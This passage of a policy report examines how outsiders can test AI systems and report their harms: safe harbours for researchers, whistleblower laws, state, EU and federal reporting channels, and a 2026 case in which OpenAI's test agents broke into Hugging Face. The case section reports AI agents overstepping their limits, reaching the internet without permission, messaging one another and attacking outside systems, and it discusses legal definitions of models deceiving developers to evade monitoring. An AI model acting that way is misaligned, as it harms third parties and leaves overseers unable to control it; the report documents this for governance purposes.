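Developers still need testing even if they clean up their training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment with a harmless stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses. Her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for one of the two concepts, but the model could still combine them.

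Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to protect this kind of testing with a narrow law. The main objection is that abusers could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. That would answer the objection but leave out every independent researcher.

The United Kingdom has taken a similar approach. In November 2025 it announced an amendment to let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The UK government said ministers could make regulations giving authorised people a defence to the relevant offences. The bill containing these plans became law on 29 April 2026, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) records. But this power doesn't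 protect anyone until ministers use it, and even then a member of the public without authorisation would have no defence.

In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI also asks American states to provide a legal safe harbour for good-faith efforts to prevent these images.

### What a safe harbour can and cannot do

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test or report in good faith under stated rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two safe harbours, one against legal action and one against account suspension.

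Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who follows its disclosure policy. It would treat their testing as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

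The company could keep all of these promises and still ban the researcher, so under the technical safe harbour it would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would offer an appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Researchers could apply for access through a programme with independent reviewers, and the company couldn't restrict a project to avoid embarrassment.

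| Risk | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | No help | The company tries to avoid bans and reverses mistaken ones |
| Lawsuit by the company | The company promises not to sue | No help |
| Lawsuit by another company | The company vouches for the researcher | No help |
| Prosecution | The company's authorisation may help the defence | No help |
| Breach of a separate secrecy agreement | No help unless the promise covers it | No help |
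| Loss of future access | No help | Independent reviewers consider applications |
| Exposure of identity | No help | No help |

A company's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor, but it can make a computer-misuse case harder to bring, because the offence depends on a lack of authorisation and the company has said it gave authorisation. It doesn't make a case over illegal images harder to bring, because a company can't authorise anyone to possess them. Longpre and colleagues say that protection against criminal charges may need a new law, though a statement of prosecution policy could help in the meantime. The next administration can withdraw such a policy.

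The product company's safe harbour promise doesn't bind other companies either. A researcher who tests the hospital's note-taking software may also be testing the developer's model and using a cloud company's computers, and both of those companies could still complain. To be safe, the researcher would have to read all three companies' policies, assuming they could find out which companies were involved.

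### The rules a tester has to follow

Safe harbours protect only people who follow the company's rules of engagement, which set out how they may test and report. The 2024 proposal borrows most of its rules from security research. Testers must stay within the systems the company has listed and must not disrupt services, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If they come across other people's data, they have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. They must report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

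Who judges whether a researcher followed the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A promise on those terms gives little protection to anyone whose findings might anger the company.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposes protecting researchers by default. Longpre and Appel, two of the authors, explain that a company should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. The company's own opinion of the researcher's motives would not be enough to justify a lawsuit. The paper also proposes a checklist for evaluators and legal wording that companies can adopt. It recommends that the rules cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, because a broad ban on "reverse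 engineering" or "automatic data collection" could deter people looking for any kind of flaw.

### What companies and platforms offer in 2026

HackerOne (2026) set out the clearest new terms in its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on 20 January. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if others bring claims over the authorised work. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

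HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page adds that a company can't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common best practice. But HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, so a researcher might still have to defend themselves in court.

Companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas the older one for security research is on by default for new programmes. Each programme that has adopted the AI safe harbour has a badge on its page. The badge doesn't extend the programme to more systems, so researchers also need to check which systems it covers.

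Many companies' own promises are still about security. IBM (2025), for instance, defines good-faith research as looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which wouldn't clearly cover testing whether a model gives wrong doses. In 2024, after seeing a draft of the safe harbour proposal, OpenAI went further than most and extended its protection to "academic model safety research". The proposal described the scope as still unclear, and a journalist or an artist like Southen might not count as academic.

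Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop described it, limited researchers to what was "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability probably existed. The rule makes sense for a leaked database, where one record is enough proof and taking a thousand would harm customers. But it doesn't suit a model that fails 2% of the time, because demonstrating the failure takes many runs. Companies could solve this by stating how many automated tests they allow.

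### Why companies keep limits

Companies' strongest reason for caution is that testing and abuse can look the same. A researcher checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon sends much the same prompts as a person who wants to make one. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would soon claim to be researchers too.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a model's answers to hurt people, or never reported the flaw, would get no protection. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which are slow anyway, but it is less convincing for account bans, because a company that sees someone asking about pathogens can't wait several months to find out whether they publish a paper.

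For accounts, the 2024 paper suggests that universities, nonprofits or government programmes vet researchers. Each organisation would get its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse by its researchers. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But people without an institution would find it harder to take part, and companies might choose only a few friendly partners.

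An appeals process would be fairer to independent researchers, though they would stay banned until someone reviewed the ban, and the reviews would take up companies' staff time. Still, banning an account immediately and restoring it within a few days would be much better than what happened to Southen, and the company wouldn't have to leave a suspicious account open.

Companies also worry that researchers will publish a flaw before anyone can fix it. A fixed waiting period of 90 days addresses much of this concern. If the researcher also needs the company's permission to publish, the company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

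### Whom whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, mostly by their employers. They do very little for people outside the company.

California's SB 53 protects developers' employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation of the law, and those responsible for handling critical safety incidents can also report catastrophic risks that break no law. The law doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who worked full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they were an employee.

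Organisations that evaluate models aren't protected from retaliation either, even for helping with a government investigation. This gap is significant because an evaluator may see a serious danger before the public does and could lose its contract for reporting it.

Laws that protect whistleblowers don't always keep their identities secret. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that developers could probably work out who had used it and that the law doesn't expressly forbid them to try. SB 53 also sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for reports that whistleblowers make to the state's attorney general.

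The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers and former employees, if they learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. It can also protect relatives who might face retaliation at work. An evaluator under contract could qualify, but a researcher who tested a public chatbot on their own initiative probably couldn't.

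California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, so it can protect the nurse at the hospital from her own employer if she reports something she reasonably believes is illegal. But a note with the wrong dose isn't necessarily illegal, and the law wouldn't protect her for reporting a danger that broke no rule.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive protects ordinary users or patients as such. A ban on dismissal would not help them, because they do not work for the developer. A user who complains about a chatbot would gain more from a rule against closing accounts in retaliation, and a patient would gain more from a promise to keep her medical details confidential.

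## Can an outsider report to a government instead?

An outsider who gets no help from a company can report to a government instead. Public authorities have no product to protect and may be able to demand records that the outsider can't get. Several now accept reports about AI from ordinary people, but most of their reporting channels cover only catastrophes or breaches of a particular law, and an injury to one person is often neither.

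Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his mother can stop taking her epilepsy tablets. It tells him she can, so she stops and ends up in hospital after a seizure. He is better placed to report this than the patient with the garbled note, because he knows which chatbot he used and still has the conversation.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features on which reporting systems differ, including who sends and receives the reports, which events count and what happens afterwards. The son has much the same practical questions, since he needs to know whether he may report, whether his mother's case qualifies, what the authority will do and whether he will hear back.

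### California's portal

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for reports under the law. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, the office invites members of the public as well as developers to submit reports confidentially.

They can use the portal to report a "critical safety incident". The statute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, requires four items:

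- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with the internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company that built it

This is far less than most company forms require. The son could give the date and describe what happened in a few minutes, and he could reasonably answer no to the question about internal use, but he would get stuck on the reasons.

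The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, sets out the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Tampering or theft:** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
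- **Catastrophe:** A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

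A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

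The mother suffered a bodily injury, but nobody stole the model's weights, and the model didn't deceive anyone at the company. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the son could try that category, but the term is a poor fit for a chatbot that answered his question. Even if the same advice had put 60 people in hospital, the case would probably not count as a catastrophe, because giving bad medical advice isn't on the law's list of model behaviors that qualify.

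He can still fill in the form. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. The statute doesn't require the office to reply to him, investigate or give reasons for ignoring him. The office or the state's attorney general may pass reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

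Critical safety incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. The exemption gives the son some privacy, and the reporting provisions don't stop him from publishing his own account. But a journalist or another family can't use the records law to get earlier reports about the same chatbot.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. CalMatters, a California news site, points out that the public therefore won't learn which models were involved. The report also covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it won't count the son's submission if nobody at Cal OES reads it.

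Cal OES's portal page doesn't give a count of submissions from the public, and nobody else appears to have published one. We know the portal exists, but not whether it has received thousands of complaints or almost none. The first yearly report might not separate the public's submissions from the companies'.

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for strengthening its AI laws. They include wider safety incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the announcement does not specify which further incidents would count or whether the state would have to read reports from the public.

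SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with the company when it releases a new model. This may be more useful to the son than the portal. He can use it without showing that anything catastrophic happened, although the law doesn't oblige the company to answer.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will both let the public submit reports when they take effect at the start of 2027, through mechanisms that closely follow California's. Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so moving to another state wouldn't help the son.

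In New York, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The relevant part of the statute, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), lists the same four items as California's law and also makes review of public reports optional. It exempts the reports from disclosure as well. The office's first yearly report isn't due until 2028.

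The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, gives the job to the state's emergency management agency, which must publish its first yearly report by January 2029. The agency shares the work with the attorney general, and both may review reports from the public. This could help someone like the son, because attorneys general also enforce consumer protection law and might have a use for a report that doesn't describe a critical safety incident. New York's office only has to consider passing reports to the state's attorney general.

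In New York and Illinois, an outsider's report to a developer can also start a deadline for the developer to notify the state. The developer has 72 hours once it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. A firm under attack from an AI agent could supply those facts by sending the developer its server logs. If the firm also files with the state, officials can compare its filing date with the developer's.

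Illinois legislators have also considered a bill that would suit the son better. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have the attorney general take reports of chatbot safety incidents from members of the public as well as companies.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains several routes that are easy to confuse, partly because they involve the same authorities.

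Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. An outsider can't file an Article 73 report but can tell the company about the incident, and the deadlines depend on when the company becomes aware of it.

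Article 73 formally applies now, but companies will probably have little to report under it until the rules for high-risk systems start. The AI Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that July's amending law, the Digital Omnibus, left that date unchanged. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of the listed uses.

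A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, but its developer may have a separate duty to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. This duty took effect in August 2025.

The European definition of a serious incident fits the son's case much better than California's does. It includes serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. If he lived in Dublin and sent the conversation and the hospital's letter to the developer, the company might well have to report the incident to the AI Office, but he would have no way of knowing whether it did.

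Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products on sale follow the rules. This right has applied since 2 August 2026. The complainant doesn't need to be a customer or to have suffered harm.

But he needs a breach to report, and dangerous advice isn't necessarily one. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. A chatbot that manipulated a lonely man for weeks into distrusting his doctors might break the ban, but one that only gave wrong information about epilepsy tablets probably wouldn't.

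He also has to find the right authority. According to Orrick, under the Omnibus the AI Office alone supervises systems made by the same company as the model they run on. A complaint about ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, should therefore go to the AI Office. If he had used a small company's health app built on an OpenAI model, the complaint should normally go to a national authority. Someone who doesn't know who built the model can't tell which authority to contact, so it would be sensible for the authorities to forward complaints to each other.

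Authorities must take Article 85 complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures. The article doesn't give the complainant a right to a decision. EU data protection law gives complainants more, because it requires authorities to tell them about the progress and outcome of their complaints.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a stronger version of this right under Article 89, also since August 2026. They can complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. The complaint must identify the developer's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. The product company in the hospital example could use Article 89 if the developer had withheld information it was required to give companies building on the model. The hospital, the doctor and the patient couldn't, but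 they could still use Article 85.

The AI Office also opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the Act anonymously in any official EU language. They get a secure inbox where the office can ask questions and update them on progress. No other route here offers a reporter as much. But the tool mainly suits people who have learned of a breach through their work. Legal protection from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began only on 2 August 2026. The son has a chat transcript but no inside knowledge of the company, so an ordinary complaint would suit him better.

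### Washington

The son's most useful federal route, and the oldest, is a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Anyone can file one about a business. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive conduct, and he doesn't have to prove that the chatbot used a frontier model or that its advice hurt 50 people.

The FTC puts complaints into a database, Consumer Sentinel, which other law enforcement agencies can search. The FTC uses the complaints to find patterns and choose investigations, but it doesn't resolve individual cases. The son would be unlikely to hear what happened or to get an explanation from the company through the agency.

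People already send complaints like his to the FTC. In 2025, WIRED used a public records request to obtain 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, dating from January 2023 to August 2025. Most were about ordinary problems such as subscriptions that people couldn't cancel, but seven alleged delusions, paranoia or similar crises. In one, a mother in Salt Lake City reported that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication.

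These complaints are unproven, and 200 is tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT. But they show that some families do complain to the FTC and that a journalist can obtain the complaints, whereas California's law prevents journalists from obtaining reports of critical safety incidents. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It is unclear how much complaints from the public influenced that decision.

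The White House has been building a different kind of channel, through which laboratories would report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

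The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for laboratories. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the limits its operator set. It excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. The guidance also covers near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out, and creates ways to share information about both kinds of event with the agencies.

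Outsiders can't use the White House process. The government designed it for laboratories and has so far announced no way for a user, researcher or family to file. This matters little for the son, whose chatbot took no actions, but more for a firm that finds an unknown AI agent on its servers, because the firm may have noticed a control incident before the laboratory did. The firm could still report a cyberattack through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's general incident form, but someone in government would have to connect that report with whatever the laboratory files.

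Congress could change these arrangements. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposed a voluntary national hub for incident reports. More recent bills focus on companies. One, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give them seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident reporting parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. If it passed without its own way for the public to report incidents, outsiders might lose all three state routes.

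| Route | Who may report | What qualifies | What happens next | What the reporter learns | The son's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California portal (2026) | Anyone | Critical safety incident | The state may review it | No guaranteed reply; anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Doesn't qualify |
| New York mechanism (January 2027) | Anyone | Same definition | The state may review it | No guaranteed reply; yearly report from 2028 | Doesn't qualify |
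| Illinois mechanism (January 2027) | Anyone | Same definition | The agency and attorney general may review it | No guaranteed reply; yearly report by 2029 | Doesn't qualify |
| EU complaint, Article 85 (August 2026) | Anyone | Suspected breach of the AI Act | The authority takes it into account | Depends on the authority | Only if he can identify a breach |
| EU complaint, Article 89 (August 2026) | Companies building on a model | Suspected breach by the model's developer | The AI Office considers it | No guaranteed outcome | Closed to him |
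| EU whistleblower tool (November 2025) | Mainly people with knowledge from their work | Suspected breach of the AI Act | The AI Office follows it up | Progress, through a secure inbox | Poor fit |
| FTC complaint | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive business conduct | It enters a law enforcement database | Usually nothing | Fits |
| White House process (in design) | AI laboratories | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | Federal officials receive it | Not applicable | Closed to him |

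An American in the son's position should probably complain to the FTC and to his state's attorney general, and send the developer the full conversation. None of them is likely to tell him why the chatbot gave that advice.

### Why the bar is so high

California's definition was a political compromise. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that had caused harm. Two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed the bill.

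Narrow thresholds are defensible. A company that faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation needs to know what it has to report, and "a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths" is clearer than "a worrying failure". An emergency office also needs to notice the theft of a dangerous model quickly, and that would be harder if companies had to report every bad answer their models gave.

Companies also have reason to fear that a frank report could be used against them. Hoefer observes that a detailed account of which safeguards failed, and when the engineers knew, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. If the law required such accounts for minor events, companies might investigate less or write less down.

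Arnold and Llerena think the state laws have gone much too far in this direction. Three of the four categories require actual harm, so the government would often hear of an event only after everyone else had. The deception category avoids that problem but requires someone to establish that the model deceived its developer and that catastrophic risk has materially increased. They argue this is circular, because officials need the report to find out those things. Even the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, arguably fell outside the definition. By late November, no AI breakout had clearly met it, according to Fischer and Presta.

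Arnold and Llerena think the law should require a brief notice for many kinds of event, including unexpected behaviour and serious security failures before anyone is hurt, and more onerous disclosures only for narrow categories. They would also let companies report less urgent events periodically. This addresses most of the arguments for narrow reporting thresholds, although officials would still need enough staff to read the notices.

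The argument for narrow thresholds is also almost entirely about companies. A member of the public faces no penalty for failing to report, has no trade secrets to lose and usually writes a page at most. Only the worry about workload applies to both groups. Yet the three state laws use one definition for both, so the concessions legislators made to developers also narrowed what the public could usefully report.

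### Models below the threshold

Even a catastrophe can fall outside these laws if the wrong model causes it. They cover "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need:

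6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

This is about 1/140 of the threshold, but such a model can run on an ordinary computer and power an agent that browses the web or controls other software.

Matias and Zhang (2026) object to thresholds of this kind in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to the RAISE Act. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that changed its strategy as it spread. They also point to the hundreds of thousands of agent tools in circulation by early 2026. About half of the agents people downloaded were for use in unconstrained environments. They want the law to consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate.

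Matias and Zhang's other main concern is open models, which anyone can download and run. The company that trained such a model usually can't see how people use it, so a law that relies on the company's reports will miss many incidents. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, with infrastructure that makes it easier to report. Outsiders matter most in these cases. If a criminal runs the worm on a downloaded model, the criminal won't report it and the developer may never know, so reporting is left to the victims and the researchers who examine their machines.

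The computing threshold does have one practical advantage, which is that a developer can work out the figure before releasing a model, whereas autonomy is a matter of judgement and can change when a customer connects the model to new tools. This is a good reason to keep the threshold for duties a company must plan for, such as publishing a safety framework. The threshold makes much less sense for a public form, because an outsider can't measure how much computing went into a chatbot and often doesn't know which model is behind it.

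Matias and Zhang's criteria might not help the son either. His chatbot had no tools and took no actions, so he would have to rely on the setting in which people used it, which was making medical decisions. A law written mainly to address runaway agents could still leave out a chatbot that gives bad advice to one family at a time.

### What officials do with the reports

California could also make better use of the reports it already invites. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examines how the state should carry out SB 53. Its title comes from the approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the law. Under this approach, companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims.

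Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build up the organisations that can assess AI systems, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They say that how California triages incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape how it manages risks for years. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES.

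Triage matters even more for the public's reports than for companies' reports, because SB 53 lets officials leave the public's unread. If Cal OES reads every submission and looks for repeated complaints about the same model, outsiders will have a real route to the state, at least for severe events. If it reads only what developers send, outsiders will be able to submit reports through a web form, but the office won't read them. It could show which it does by publishing how many reports the public submitted and how many of those it reviewed.

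## Who discovered the AI agent break-ins of 2026, and who was told?

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test acted on the systems of organisations not involved in the tests. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or filling in a web form. The affected organisations ranged from a technology company with its own security team to a city police department. None had any warning, so the cases give a fair idea of how much an outsider can see when an AI system fails.

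### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | What people noticed or reported |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
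| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store, shuts it down and reports the vulnerability to the software's maker |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
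| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours. The intruder had moved through its network over a weekend. The timing probably delayed the response, since one of the company's later fixes was to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

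By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or who was running it. The company suggested that the model was either a jailbroken commercial one or an open one without restrictions. The attack actually came from a developer testing its own models with some safeguards turned off, a possibility Hugging Face had not raised.

The company therefore had no developer to report to. It went to law enforcement, published what it knew and gave an email address for anyone with a security concern.

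AI companies' safeguards also made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers. A smaller victim might not have had the equipment or staff to do that.

### How the two companies made the connection

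OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Apparently, neither company realised at the time that the attacker was OpenAI's own agent. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. At first, nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

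Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal software store. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had recognised that name as OpenAI's before the conversation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they put it together because OpenAI was trying to fix what looked like a separate problem.

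OpenAI published a statement the following day. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems, but said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally" (OpenAI, 2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters story whose sources said instead that OpenAI was unaware of the breakout until Hugging Face's post. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* reports that OpenAI told Reuters the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

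OpenAI's August report mostly reconciles the two versions. The company's own alert did detect suspicious activity on its systems, but three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Well before that, OpenAI staff had known about the agents' takeover of the software store on 5 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

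Outsiders could not see any of those signals. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June, the break-in that Hugging Face detected would probably not have happened.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR, and the third was a METR collaborator from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

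OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The researchers also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI staff. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which no outsider could have learned from Hugging Face's logs.

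The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions about which models took part, their instructions, what they did, their reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. It excluded OpenAI's investigation process, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security damage, so the researchers could not check when OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem or whether they should have acted sooner. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but much of the timeline before 16 July depends on OpenAI's own account.

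OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI cut nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis. They admit they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

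The evidence also had gaps. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limitations, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set.

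The researchers had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They didn't notice it lying about the transcripts, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data. In this case METR had most of the transcripts and some interviews, which is far more than any victim or member of the public could expect. Its findings are good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI handled the warnings.

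### What California and the EU were told

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September by the AI governance think tank GovAI, says that OpenAI notified European authorities about the break-in, but not when. European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

California officials said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 9 September 2026). Officials and the public could still read about the break-in in the companies' July statements. But the law did not require OpenAI to answer the state's questions about who had noticed what, and Hugging Face could not have made its own evidence a mandatory report by filing it with the state.

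On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major AI developer to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

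OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would easily fit this definition, but an agent submitting false information through a public web form probably wouldn't, because the form has no security controls to get past. A duty to monitor would help victims only if developers also had to warn them.

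### Visa applications and a false murder tip

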